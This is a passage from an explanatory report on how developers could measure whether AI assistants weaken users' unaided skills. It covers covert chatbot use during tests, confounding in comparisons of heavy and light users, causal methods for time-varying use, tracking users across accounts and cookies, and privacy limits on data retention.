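None of this helps measure how the individual programmer's skill has changed. Even with 20 items per test, the error in her change between two tests is √2 × 0.50, or 0.71 SD, so the 95 percent interval is about 1.4 SD either way. The effects under study are probably 0.1 or 0.2 SD. Narrowing the interval to 0.2 SD either way would take about 960 items per test, or 64 hours of debugging each time. If a product used a five-item test to tell individual users that their skills were slipping, it would mostly be reporting noise.

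### Covert use of another assistant

The programmer can still open a competitor's assistant in another window when the developer's is switched off. The developer can search its own logs for the text of the test problems, but it has no access to the competitor's logs.

In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) measured how often people use chatbots to answer online surveys. In July and August 2025 they paid 250 people to answer questions about drones, and recorded their keystrokes, copying and pasting. They flagged a participant as a suspected chatbot user if that person copied survey text and pasted in text from elsewhere, pasted at least once per open question, or admitted using a chatbot. On Prolific, a recruitment platform many academics use, they flagged 8 percent of people who took the basic survey. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, an older platform, they flagged 84 percent.

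A study funded by Prolific found much lower rates. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, fewer than 1 percent of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies contained text that was probably not written by a human, compared with about 16 percent of 400 responses from Mechanical Turk. But the study mainly aimed to detect chatbots that fill in surveys by themselves. *Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these programs from people who get a chatbot's help with some answers. (Of the five researchers, one works for Prolific and another used to advise it.) Such people are the greater threat to an unaided test of known users. Prolific's detector correctly sorted 125 surveys completed by chatbots and 124 completed by humans, but this is not evidence that it would notice a programmer who asked for help on one bug in five.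 Outside researchers cannot check whether it would, because Prolific has not given them access to the tool.

Simple ways to deter or detect AI use have a mixed record. Xu and Malkin asked 50 people on Prolific not to use AI, and none were suspected of using it, compared with 4 of the 50 who weren't asked. Chance could easily produce a difference of four people, but the request is easy to make. Asking Prolific participants afterwards whether they had used AI was useless because everyone denied it, including those whose copying and pasting suggested otherwise. When copy and paste were blocked on Mechanical Turk, at least 27.5 percent of participants may still have used AI, and 29 percent of the responses were now of very low quality, such as a bare "yes" to an open question.

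AI use is also harder to detect in test answers than in survey answers. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers had noticed AI-written answers from online workers, and the most common sign was the writing style, which a test answer like "line 14" doesn't have. Xu and Malkin doubt that people retype a chatbot's answers, because it would save no time, but retyping two words takes a second. A test that pays for correct answers also gives people a better reason to cheat than a survey does, so the rate could well be higher than 8 percent.

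The effect of cheating on the comparison depends mostly on whether the groups cheat equally. If a share c of a group uses a chatbot and scores h, while the rest average s, the group's average is (1 − c)s + ch. With c at 8 percent in both groups, a true version effect of 3 points shrinks to 2.8, a minor loss. If c is instead 2 percent under version A and 8 percent under version B, with h = 95 and s = 60, cheating alone puts B about 2 points ahead. The bias could easily favour the worse version, because a version that leaves people less able to work alone may also make them more likely to get help during the test.

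Supervising the tests is the most direct remedy for cheating. The comparison of supervised and unsupervised mathematics tests in the previous section suggests that supervision can make a large difference, although some of the Middlebury students broke the rules in supervised labs. To save money, a developer might supervise a random subset of people and use their scores to check the rest. But with 100 supervised people in each group, the difference between the groups' average scores has a standard error of 0.14 SD, so the check could expose massive cheating but couldn't rule out a bias of 0.1 SD. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 SD takes 800 supervised people per group, and with that many the developer might as well use the supervised scores alone.

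### Effort, practice and the match to real work

People who do not cheat may still not try, and those who have lost their assistant may skip more problems, as happened in two of the three trials by Liu and colleagues. The developer can pay for correct answers, but this also rewards cheating, so it works best under supervision. Offering the bonus to a random half of each group would be more informative than offering it to everyone. If version B's users trail by 4 points without the bonus and by 1 point with it, most of the gap was probably due to effort. However, this estimate is less precise, because the difference between the two gaps has twice the standard error of the overall gap.

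Skipped problems should count as failures in the main score, with the share of problems attempted reported alongside it. Ignoring skipped problems would inflate the scores of users who attempt only the easy ones.

Researchers often discard people who finish suspiciously fast. In Xu and Malkin's surveys, the suspected chatbot users took longer than everyone else, with a median of about 10 minutes against 6, though the difference was not statistically significant. Discarding fast finishers might catch careless people but miss those who used a chatbot. Discarding people after random assignment can also make the two groups no longer comparable, as it did in the first fraction trial. It is safer to keep everyone in the main analysis and check whether the result holds without the doubtful cases.

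Tests also give users practice, so fixing five bugs alone at month zero may raise the score at month six. If both groups take the same tests, most of this gain cancels out of the comparison, unless the tests change behaviour differently in the two groups. For example, the programmer might discover at month three that she can no longer write a loop without help, and decide to stop using the assistant on Fridays. The study would then measure the effect of a version plus the warnings users get from regular testing. To check for this, the developer can give the earlier tests to a random half of each group and compare the halves at month six. It should also withhold the answers, never give anyone the same problem twice, and retire problems that suddenly become easier, since somebody has probably posted them online.

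The mismatch with real work is harder to fix. The programmer spends much of her day reading a large codebase and deciding which bug matters, and a four-minute problem involves little of either. Using real bugs from users who agree to share them would help. The developer could also ask a smaller sample to spend half a day on a realistic project without AI, and have experienced programmers grade the results without knowing which version of the assistant each person had used.

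If the short test measures the right skill, its scores should correlate with the project grades, but the correlation is limited to the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. For a five-item test with a reliability of 0.5 and a project grade with a reliability of 0.7, the limit is √0.35, or 0.59, so an observed correlation of 0.5 would be quite good. Even with a good correlation, a version of the assistant that trains users on short puzzles could raise their test scores without improving their projects, so the developer should compare project grades between versions too.

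### OpenAI's Learning Outcomes Measurement Suite

In March 2026, OpenAI announced a related effort in education, the Learning Outcomes Measurement Suite, which it developed with Estonia's University of Tartu and the SCALE Initiative, an education research group at Stanford. Most of the suite's five components do not measure what students can do alone.

| Component | What it does | Does it give an unaided score? |
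|---|---|---|
| System instructions | Make ChatGPT follow a chosen teaching approach | No, they are a treatment |
| Learning interaction classifiers | Find "learning moments" in de-identified chats and label features such as engagement and error correction | No |
| Learning quality graders | Score each moment on whether the learner achieved the objective and whether the exchange followed good teaching principles | No |
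| Longitudinal learning graders | Track changes in the same learner's chats over time, including engagement, persistence and strategies for planning and checking one's own thinking | No |
| Standardised cognitive and metacognitive measures | Give third-party tests of abilities such as critical thinking, creativity and memory before, during and after access | Yes, if students take them without help |

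Schools and other partners can add their own data where they have it, such as exam scores, classroom observations and attendance.

Like all signals from aided work, the graders have the weakness described in the previous section. System instructions that make ChatGPT ask more questions will make students write more explanations, and a grader may score this as persistence or reflection even if the students learn no more. A commentator in Durham University's *OpenAI says AI is good for learning* is suspicious of a company that invents a new measure to show that its own product works. The third-party tests partly answer this objection, since OpenAI did not write them, but the chat graders do not.

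Students take the third-party tests through ChatGPT, and OpenAI's announcement does not explain how it prevents them from getting help there or in another window. The tests also measure very general abilities, so for most uses they are far-transfer items. A student could learn a lot of economics from ChatGPT and do no better on a memory test. Tests of the subject itself are more likely to detect such a gain. The SCALE Initiative lists a 2026 trial by Harrison and colleagues in which pupils assigned to an AI tutoring platform scored higher on science tests than pupils doing their usual revision, with an effect size of 0.33.

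OpenAI's own trial, which did use subject exams, tested study mode, a setting in which ChatGPT guides students through a problem and checks their understanding. More than 300 college students preparing for exams in neuroscience and microeconomics first took quizzes so that OpenAI could adjust for what they already knew. One group then studied with ordinary online resources and no AI. The other two groups had access to study mode in nominal 40-minute sessions before each exam. They used two variants of it and swapped variants between subjects.

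In microeconomics, students with access to study mode scored roughly 15 percent higher than the control group. The gain is relative, so a control average of 60 would correspond to 69 with study mode. In neuroscience, students with access also scored higher, but OpenAI could not distinguish the difference from zero. Technical problems had reduced the time some students spent in study mode. Both results are intention-to-treat.

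The microeconomics result is encouraging, but OpenAI was still analysing the data when it published. No group used ordinary ChatGPT, so the trial cannot show that guiding students works better than answering them. It estimates the access effect of study mode, not the version effect relative to the standard assistant. OpenAI says the important question is whether the gains last, and exams taken soon after a study session cannot answer it.

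### The Estonian study

The long-run evidence is supposed to come from Estonia, where OpenAI, with the University of Tartu and Stanford, announced a study of nearly 20,000 students aged 16 to 18 over several months. The students can use ITI, an app based on ChatGPT that asks questions and guides them to work out the answer themselves. Apolitical's *AI Leap* describes the study as a randomised trial that combines chat logs with standardised tests.

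No results on learning had appeared by autumn 2026. Ivo Visak, who heads the national programme, puts the number of participants at just over 9,000 in *Enne pärisaru ja siis tehisaru* and expects the first substantial answers at the end of the year. He says the usage data do not yet justify any claim that ITI has improved learning. OpenAI's *A consequential moment for AI and education* calls research on the effectiveness of AI for learning "early and mixed". The same newsletter mentions a Bocconi University study in which AI improved the quality of students' work, but that study appears to have measured aided performance.

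It is not clear what the Estonian researchers randomised. Apolitical also reports that all students in the two year groups got access to the app in late January 2026, which would leave no comparison group unless the researchers staggered access or varied the app. Most Estonian students were already using commercial chatbots. Kuulutaja's *TI-Hüppe esimene õppeaasta* reports that some students prefer a rival app because it gives them the answer at once. So even a well-designed comparison would mostly show how ITI differs from ordinary chatbots, and would show little about how it compares with using no AI.

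Low use may also hide an effect. ERR News' *€2 million tender seeks developer of schools AI learning platform* cites about 3,200 weekly users, or one in six students with a licence. If these students gained 0.2 SD and the rest gained nothing, the average effect would be 0.03 SD, and detecting it would take about 14,000 students per group. The programme's agreement with OpenAI ends in February 2027. If another company wins the tender, a longer follow-up will mix the effects of two assistants.

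### Tests that people already take

Some scores for unaided work already exist without any special study. Martin Filippov, a mathematics teacher quoted in ERR Novaator's *Õpetaja*, no longer grades homework, only paper tests that pupils take in class. Supervised school and university exams also measure unaided work, on a larger scale. Nearly every student in a course takes them and has good reason to try, and nobody has to pay for the testing.

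But the exam covers only the syllabus, on a date the school chooses. Scores also depend on practice with the format. Filippov found that exam results rose by about 11 to 16 percent among pupils who used a website with past papers and worked solutions, and he thinks the exam-like problems were part of the reason. An assistant that drills pupils well on past papers could therefore look more effective when judged by their exam scores than by a test of the same mathematics in a new form.

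Rated chess comes closer to a continuous measurement. In the Elo system, a player rated D points above an opponent has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)), so a lead of 100 points means an expected 64 percent of the points. This is the item response model from the previous section with an opponent in place of a question. A player who enters tournaments regularly answers dozens of such questions a year, usually with full effort and, when the games take place over the board, under supervision. (Online games have the same problem of covert help as online tests.)

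Ratings only measure players relative to each other, though. If AI coaching made every player in the pool equally worse, their expected results and ratings would stay the same. A developer could use ratings to compare two randomly assigned groups of players in the same pool, but not to find out whether players in general have become stronger since they got an assistant. An exam with fixed questions does not have this limitation.

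The junior programmer has no comparable test. She might take a supervised certification exam, or a coding interview without AI if she applies for another job, but people who apply for other jobs are not a random sample. Codeforces contests that forbid AI have a similar problem, since only strong competitors reach them.

Even a good outcome measure does not show how competent users would have become without the assistant. Marina Lepp and Joosep Kaimre studied AI use and academic results among 231 students. Their conclusion is the title of a Research in Estonia article, *Frequent use of artificial intelligence may hinder students’ academic performance* (2025). If students chose how often to use AI, the result could reflect differences in prior ability.

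## Comparing heavy users with light users

Lepp and Kaimre compared students by how often they use AI. This is the easiest kind of study for a developer to run, because the developer already has logs of how much each person uses the assistant and needs only one unaided test, with no control group. If the heaviest users do worst on that test, the result doesn't establish that the assistant made them worse.

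In Li and colleagues' Connect Four study, players who used generative AI more than a few times a week were over-represented among those who struggled with the unaided puzzle (p < 0.01). Li and colleagues call the result exploratory and do not claim to know its cause. That caution is justified because the players had these habits before the study, and whatever made the puzzle hard for them may also have led them to use AI.

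### Why some people use it more

The most obvious reason some people use an assistant more than others is that they find the task harder. Wu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development*, report that weaker participants in a puzzle experiment asked an AI for help on 37 percent of problems and stronger ones on 22 percent. This selection by ability makes an assistant look harmful to heavy users even if it has no effect on their skill.

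Deadlines probably have the same effect. In its June Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) found that requests about taxes were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. A programmer who works from one deadline to the next will use an assistant more and have less time to work things out, so she might learn little with or without the assistant.

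Differences between jobs tend to make the assistant look beneficial. Fan combined Anthropic's usage data with the education requirements of 670 US occupations. Average exposure to AI was 12 to 13 percent in occupations that require at least a bachelor's degree and below 1 percent in those that require little preparation. Heavy users therefore include many people who would do well on most written tests anyway. Task difficulty can have the same effect. If a company gives its best programmers the hardest bugs, those programmers will have more reason to consult the assistant and will also learn more from their work.

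Motivation could bias the comparison in either direction. An ambitious beginner might ask the assistant to explain everything, or might refuse to use it. *Would a Short Explanation Immediately Help?*, a study of help-seeking in mathematics, warns that students who request help often differ from other students in engagement, persistence and prior knowledge. The assistant would look harmful if people who give up easily ask sooner, and beneficial if conscientious people ask more follow-up questions.

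There is no reason to expect these biases to cancel. The net bias probably also differs between products, so a developer can't measure it in a homework app and subtract it from the results for a coding tool.

### An assistant with no effect

Suppose the assistant changes nobody's skill, but weaker programmers use it more, so that use and ability have a correlation of −0.3. The developer splits users at the median amount of use. If use follows a bell curve, the average heavy user is 0.8 SD above the mean and the average light user is 0.8 SD below it, a difference of 1.6 SD. The heavy users will therefore score about 0.3 × 1.6, or 0.48 SD, lower when tested without the assistant, which is several times the effects of 0.1 or 0.2 SD that researchers would be looking for in a real study.

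The developer could compare only people with the same baseline test score, but test scores are partly luck. If a heavy user and a light user both score 60 at the start, the heavy user is more likely to have been lucky, because heavy users are weaker on average. That luck is unlikely to repeat at month six, so the heavy user will tend to score lower then even if the assistant had no effect. With a baseline reliability of 0.7, adjusting for the baseline score removes about 70 percent of the false gap and leaves 0.15 SD.

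| Baseline test | Reliability | False gap that remains, in SDs of skill |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.48 |
| 5 items | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 12 items | 0.7 | 0.15 |
| 20 items | 0.8 | 0.10 |
| 45 items | 0.9 | 0.05 |

Short tests are efficient for comparing randomly assigned groups because luck affects both groups equally. They are poor baselines for adjusting comparisons between heavy and light users, since a five-item test leaves half the bias in place.

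Recruiting more people makes a false finding of harm more likely. If the final test also has a reliability of 0.7, the adjusted analysis would show a statistically significant harm about four times in five with 1,000 users, and almost every time with 4,000. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate the problem with ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, which both rise on hot days. When they adjusted for people's ratings of the heat (reliability 0.4) instead of the recorded temperature, 92 percent of simulated studies with 120 observations still linked ice cream to drowning. They recommend models that include measurement error. These can remove the 0.15 SD if the developer knows the test's reliability, but they don't correct for deadlines or motivation.

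*Matching* is an alternative to regression. It pairs each heavy user with a light user who had the same recorded history, such as baseline score, job and past use, and compares their later outcomes. In *PanelMatch*, Rauh, Kim and Imai (2025) describe software that does this for repeated measurements. They point out that matching relies less than the usual regressions on assumptions about the mathematical form of the relationships. But it still assumes that the records contain everything important, and matching on a noisy score leaves much the same gap as adjusting for it.

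### When skill and use affect each other

So far we have assumed that ability affects use but not the reverse. In a real job, each probably affects the other. The programmer asks for more help because she is behind, the help changes how quickly she catches up, and her new skill level affects how much help she asks for next month.

Ordinary regression can't handle this loop, even with perfect measurements. *Understanding Marginal Structural Models for Time-Varying Exposures* (Shinozaki and Suzuki, 2020) uses an invented cohort of 15,000 people whose counterfactual outcomes are all known. The paper is for epidemiologists, but its numbers can just as well describe people using an assistant.

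In months one to three, 4,500 people are randomly assigned to use the assistant and 10,500 to go without it. At month three, 20 percent of the users are behind, compared with 60 percent of the others, so the assistant helps. In months four to six, everyone chooses whether to use it. Among people who have not used it before, 90 percent of those who are behind start using it, compared with 20 percent of those who are not. At month six, everyone takes an unaided test.

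| Method | Failure rate, never used | Failure rate, always used | Apparent effect, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 66% | 48% | −18 |
| Raw comparison | 39% | 51% | +12 |
| Ordinary adjustment for being behind at month three | 59% | 59% | 0 |
| g-formula | 66% | 48% | −18 |

The raw comparison makes a helpful assistant look harmful. Most people who fell behind without the assistant then started using it, so those who never used it are mainly people who were doing well.

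Ordinary adjustment compares people with the same standing at month three and then applies the same mix, 48 percent behind, to both groups. This removes the part of the assistant's benefit that came from keeping people from falling behind. It also compares unlike people, because someone who keeps up for three months without help is probably stronger than someone who keeps up with help. But leaving out month-three standing gives the raw comparison, which is worse. *Making fair comparisons in pregnancy medication safety studies* calls this a "double bind" and gives the example of antidepressants. Severe depression leads to more antidepressant use, which changes later severity, so standard adjustment for severity is always biased.

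The *g-formula* solves the problem by giving each history of use its own mix of people who are behind and people who are not. Without early use, 60 percent of people are behind at month three. If they continue without the assistant, 90 percent of those who are behind fail, as do 30 percent of the rest, so the overall failure rate is 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 30 = 66 percent.

*Inverse-probability weighting* reaches the same answer by giving more weight to people who made unusual choices. Of the 6,300 people who fell behind without the assistant, only 630 stayed off it, a probability of 0.1, so each of those 630 counts 1/0.1 = 10 times. Of the 4,200 who kept up, 3,360 stayed off it, so each of those counts 1/0.8 = 1.25 times. The weighted group again contains 6,300 people who were behind and 4,200 who were not, the same numbers as before anyone chose whether to use the assistant.

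Analysts often combine these weights with a *marginal structural model*, an equation for the average outcome under each possible history. *Addressing missing data in the estimation of time‐varying treatments* uses a simple form, which for six months of assistance would be

average of Y(6, h) = α + β₁a₁ + β₂a₂ + … + β₆a₆,

where aₜ is 1 if the person used the assistant in month t and 0 otherwise. Each β is the effect of one month's use on the final score, including any effect that runs through her skill in between.

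Weighting requires both users and non-users of the assistant among every kind of person. If all 6,300 people had used it, there would be no non-users to compare them with. "Using the assistant" must also mean roughly the same thing for everyone, which is doubtful when it covers both asking for an explanation and asking for finished code.

The hardest requirement for weighting is a record of everything that influences both next month's use and the final score. In the invented cohort, this is a person's standing at month three. For the programmer, it is her unaided skill at month three, which the logs don't record, so weighting cannot work for a developer who has only logs. Weighting might work reasonably well with regular unaided tests, but noise in those tests would leave some bias, and any peculiarity of the 630 people would count tenfold.

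### Comparing a person with herself

In a *within-person* comparison, the developer compares the programmer's scores in months when she used the assistant a lot with her scores in months when she used it little. Her talent, schooling and temperament are the same in both, so they cancel out even if nobody measured them. Economists call this a fixed-effects model.

Imai and Kim (2019), in *When Should We Use Unit Fixed Effects Regression Models for Causal Inference*, show that these models assume that past treatment does not directly influence the current outcome, and that past outcomes do not influence current treatment. A study of long-run skill will probably violate both assumptions, because it is designed to measure the lasting influence of past use, and because people who are doing badly ask for more help.

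Suppose each month of use permanently lowers the programmer's skill by one point, and she would otherwise have stayed at 60. She uses the assistant for three months and then stops. Her month-end scores are 59, 58, 57, 57, 57 and 57. She averages 58 in the months with the assistant and 57 in the months without it, so the assistant appears to raise her score by one point when it actually lowered it by three.

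A within-person comparison can account for constant unrecorded differences between people but not for feedback, while weighting can account for feedback only if there are no important unrecorded differences. Imai and Kim describe this as a trade-off, and studying long-run skill requires accounting for both problems. The choice of method can matter a good deal. When Beck and colleagues estimated the effect of a tutoring program's help in three ways, the results diverged.

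### Matched and randomised comparisons in one experiment

The experiment by Wu and colleagues included a matched comparison and a randomised one. It used much the same ordering puzzle and the same three phases as *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, with AI available only in the middle phase. Of the 132 people in the analysis, 42 had no AI, 47 could ask an AI to reveal the position of one of the six objects, and 43 could ask it to reveal three. Participants who solved the puzzle lost 0.2 points for each request.

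For the matched comparison, Wu and colleagues defined heavy users as people who asked for help on more than 40 percent of problems. They paired each of the 24 heavy users with someone who had never asked for help but had performed similarly in the first phase. In the last phase, heavy users placed an average of 4.15 objects correctly, against 4.99 for their matches (p < 0.01). They also took longer, 116 seconds per puzzle against 78, so they were not simply rushing. The 36 lighter users did slightly better than their own matches, 4.95 against 4.61 (p = 0.08).

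The randomised comparison looks more reassuring. In the last phase, the group that could reveal three objects did not differ significantly from the no-AI group. The group that could reveal only one did worse, but with p = 0.08. Wu and colleagues count that as significant, though most researchers would not.

Selection may explain some of the matched result. The first phase could be as short as four puzzles, so the matching relied on a noisy baseline. Weaker participants asked for more help, so we would expect the heavy users' matches in the control group to score lower than the light users' matches. They scored higher, 4.99 against 4.61, though the difference is within chance. If they had also scored 4.61, the heavy users' deficit would have been 0.46 objects instead of 0.84.

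But the two results do not contradict each other. With 42 and 43 people, the randomised comparison could reliably detect only effects of about 0.6 SD. Now suppose the matched differences were entirely causal, so that heavy use cost 0.84 objects and light use gained 0.34. Of the 90 people who had access to either AI, 24 were heavy users, 36 were light users and 30 never asked. The average effect of access would then be

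(24 × −0.84 + 36 × 0.34) / 90 = −0.09 objects,

or about −0.09 SD. Even if light use had no effect at all, the average would be only −0.22 SD. The trial would probably have missed either one, so its null result neither clears heavy use nor exposes the matching as wrong.

The outcomes also differ, since the matched comparison measures accuracy and time separately and the randomised one measures correct objects per minute. The heavy users include people from both AI groups, so any harm from the less informative AI could contribute to their deficit. Wu and colleagues mostly write about associations, but in their introduction they say that the effect "is driven by usage behavior", a stronger claim than 24 matched pairs can support.

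The AI's effect on weaker and stronger participants is a better clue. Wu and colleagues split people by their scores from before the AI was available, so the comparisons within each half are still randomised. Among weaker participants, those who could reveal three objects went on to place 2.63 objects per minute, against 3.36 for those without AI. Among stronger participants, the figures were 5.19 and 4.82. The AI may have harmed weaker participants and helped stronger ones, with little effect on average, but each cell had only about 20 people, so this is a hypothesis for a larger trial to test.

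Self-selection inside trials is a general problem. Fan's review includes three experiments that randomised what kind of help people got, but none that randomised how people actually used it. At Middlebury, students who had the AI write for them lost their advantage once it was gone. In the October 2026 version of their paper, Contractor and Reyes place only 9 percent of AI users in that category, which is about seven students. (This version puts the gain from access to AI at 0.28 SD on the immediate test and 0.21 SD a week later.)

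### Are experienced users better?

In its March Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) compared people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with newer users, using conversations from one week in February. Experienced users were about 5 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation. The difference was 3 points when Anthropic compared users doing the same narrow task, and 4 points when it also controlled for the model, the type of use and the country.

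The Decoder reported that getting good results from AI is "a skill that improves with practice". Anthropic more cautiously says that the pattern is consistent with learning by doing, but that early adopters may be more technical, and that people who signed up a year ago and have since left are not in the data.

The whole difference could arise because users who succeed less often are more likely to leave. Suppose nobody ever improves, but half of new users succeed in 80 percent of their conversations, perhaps because Claude suits their work better, and the other half succeed in 60 percent. New users then average 70 percent. If 70 percent of the first half and 30 percent of the second are still using Claude after six months, the remaining users average 74 percent. Anthropic's controls rule out some simple explanations, such as experienced users bringing easier types of task, but not this one,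 because two people with the same task in the same country can still differ in how well Claude serves them.

Following the same people from sign-up would be more informative than comparing old and new users in one week. But Claude improves over time, so the developer would have to compare each person's progress with the success of newcomers on the same date.

The outcome is a more basic problem for measuring unaided competence. Claude judges whether each conversation succeeded, so the analysis concerns aided performance, and experienced users may have learned mainly how to use Claude. Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, found that skill at using a model can be quite separate from unaided competence. They randomly assigned people to study a technical subject with a language model or with traditional resources. The gains from the model depended on how well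 people could elicit, filter and check its answers, and neither grades nor prior knowledge predicted them. Six months of practice with Claude could therefore improve a programmer's prompts without improving her unaided debugging.

Users' own reports of their skills can't replace tests. Anthropic's June report links survey answers from about 9,700 users to their usage, and those who delegate the most feel that their skills are becoming more valuable. They may be right about the job market, but their answers are not evidence that they can do more alone. In the puzzle experiment, weaker participants with the more informative AI were more confident than stronger ones that they had found a strategy (4.37 against 4.04), though they did much worse in the last phase.

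### Uses of observational data

Usage data can still show which effects are worth testing. According to *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), the colonoscopy study described earlier compared 795 procedures before AI was introduced with 648 afterwards. That comparison can't establish a cause, but it is a good reason to run a trial. Fan proposes using observational data to check whether the habits that look risky in trials are associated with lower unaided scores in ordinary use, whether heavier use is associated with a larger deficit, and which users these patterns hold for. A pattern that persists after controlling for selection and recurs at several sites would deserve more attention, although a stable confounder could also produce it.

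Knowing the direction of a bias sometimes makes a comparison easier to interpret. If less skilled people use an assistant more, and heavy users still do better on a later unaided test, differences in initial skill can't explain the result. The developer would still have to consider job type and motivation, but the case for a benefit would be stronger than the raw difference suggests. A deficit among the same heavy users would be much harder to interpret, because their lower initial skill could also explain it.

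Observational data also help developers plan trials and apply their results. Developers can use the data to estimate how many people use the assistant heavily, which strongly affects the size of the average effect, as the puzzle experiment illustrates. When a developer randomises access, it can also run the matched analysis on the same users and the same test. If matching gives −0.4 SD and random assignment implies −0.1 SD for the same kind of use, the developer can estimate that matching is biased by about −0.3 SD for its product, and has good reason to distrust the next matched comparison made without a trial.

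## Linking one person's sessions under privacy limits

Most of the methods in the previous section follow the same users over time. For that, a developer needs an identifier that stays with each person, all of the person's relevant sessions, and a link from those sessions to an outcome such as an unaided test score. Deployment logs often lack all three.

At work, the junior programmer uses her employer's enterprise account, which the developer may not be allowed to inspect. In the evenings she practises Python on a personal account, which her brother also uses to write his essays. On the train she asks quick questions on her phone without logging in. She deletes some chats and has others in a temporary mode that leaves no history. When she wants code and the assistant gives her a hint instead, she switches to a competitor's assistant. The developer's record of her therefore contains only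 part of her evening practice, mixed with her brother's essays.

Gaps in a person's linked sessions can bias results as well as add noise. If a user deletes the chats in which the assistant did all the work, the remaining chats make it look as if she mostly asks for explanations. Use of rival assistants can bias an estimate up or down. Suppose each hour with any assistant changes later unaided scores by β points, and people who spend one more hour with the developer's assistant spend b more hours with rivals on average. A comparison based on the developer's logs alone then estimates β(1 + b) per hour. If people divide a fixed amount of use between products, b is −1 and the estimate is zero even when the effect is real. If people who like assistants use all of them more, b might be 0.5, and the estimate is 1.5 times the true effect.

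When accounts are randomly assigned to versions of the assistant, missing sessions don't bias the comparison, because the developer needs only each account's assigned version and its owner's test score. But if one version's hints lead people to use a rival that writes their code, the measured effect of that version includes the rival's effect on their skills, and the developer can't detect this from its own logs.

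### Cookies and accounts

Websites use a cookie, a small piece of data stored in the browser, to recognise visitors who haven't logged in. Someone who clears her cookies or uses another device looks like a new visitor, so an experiment will randomly assign her to a version again.

Suppose versions A and B differ by 0.2 SD after six months, every month contributes equally to that difference, and a fifth of users get a new cookie each month. On average, people have spent (1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … + 0.8⁵) / 6, or 61 percent, of the six months under their current cookie. Their earlier months are split evenly between A and B in both groups, so those months cancel out. The measured difference is therefore about 0.12 SD, and detecting it takes 2.6 times as many people as detecting 0.2 SD.

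The developer could analyse only people who kept one cookie throughout, but that leaves a third of the users (0.8⁵), those who rarely clear cookies or change devices. Analytics Toolkit's *What does "Cookie Churn" mean?* warns that the versions being compared can also affect how often cookies are replaced, which would bias the comparison.

Dmitriev, Frasca and colleagues (2016), in *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments*, discuss cookie stability as one of four problems in long experiments, along with survivorship bias, selection bias and perceived trends. They caution that these problems may affect the results more than any true difference between the groups does.

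Logins solve most of the cookie problem, because an account keeps its history and its assigned version when the user changes phones. But one person may have several accounts. For this reason, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, expect their count of more than 700 million weekly users in July 2025 to somewhat exceed the number of people. They also excluded logged-out users, a minority, from their analysis of messages. If the programmer has two accounts assigned to different versions, her exposure is diluted, as it is with cookies. Matching accounts by phone number or payment card would catch some of these cases, but the developer would have to use more personal data.

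### What a developer may keep and use

A developer can study a person's chats only for as long as it stores them. In August 2025, Anthropic extended storage of consumer chats to five years unless users opted out of having their chats used for training, according to Liberal.gr's *Anthropic*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Until then it had normally deleted them within 30 days. Under a 30-day limit, a developer could not go back in month six to see how someone worked in month one. It could classify each month's chats before deleting them and keep only the labels, but the labels would still be data about a person.

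Terms can also change during a study. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such terms, lists Anthropic privacy policies that took effect on 12 January and 8 July 2026. A participant who joined in December 2025 and took the last test in August 2026 would have come under at least three versions.

Data from programmers' working days is probably unavailable to outside researchers. The 2025 change did not apply to business, education or API customers (those who connect their own software to the model). In November 2026, Metz reported in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that companies using Anthropic's most capable models could now keep the required 30 days of prompts and replies on their own cloud services. The companies hold the encryption keys, and Anthropic cannot read the data even when its scanning software raises an alert. OpenAI offers eligible customers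 zero retention and is testing a system that would hide prompts from OpenAI even during processing. A long-run study of programmers at work would therefore need their employers to run it or at least share data.

Outside evaluators cannot get around these privacy limits. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, now have access to Anthropic's systems similar to that of the company's own risk staff, but they cannot access customer data.

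Even where the data exists, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, ties its use to the purpose for which the company collected it. Under the European Data Protection Board's draft *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026), reuse for genuine scientific research is presumed compatible with that purpose, though the company still needs a legal basis. Commercial funding does not disqualify a project. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the guidelines give a drug company's clinical trial as an example of research that qualifies and a retailer's analysis of sales data for marketing as one that does not. A skill study with a fixed protocol and published results seems closer to the trial.

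The developer also wants to train on the results, which is harder to justify. Cuatrecasas' *Processing Personal Data for Scientific Research* explains that the presumption of compatibility stops applying if a project shifts towards commercial use or goes beyond the original consent. The company then has to assess compatibility itself and may need a new legal basis. Training a commercial model on individual test scores could well count as such a shift. Using a group average raises fewer problems because it doesn't reveal any one person's score.

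Asking for consent at the start avoids some of this. The draft guidelines allow *broad consent*, in which people agree to an area of research before its exact purposes are known, with extra safeguards. They also allow *dynamic consent*, in which people decide about each project as its purpose becomes clear. The programmer could agree to research on AI and skills in general, then decide separately about each test and any use in training. The developer would have to be fairly specific from the beginning. Baker Botts' *EDPB Issues Draft Guidelines for Use of Personal Data for Scientific Research* notes that companies may not store data for unspecified "scientific research purposes" and must regularly review whether they still need it.

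She can also ask the developer to erase her data later. Under the research exception, the developer can refuse only if erasure would probably make the research impossible or seriously impair it, which would be hard to argue for one person among 800.

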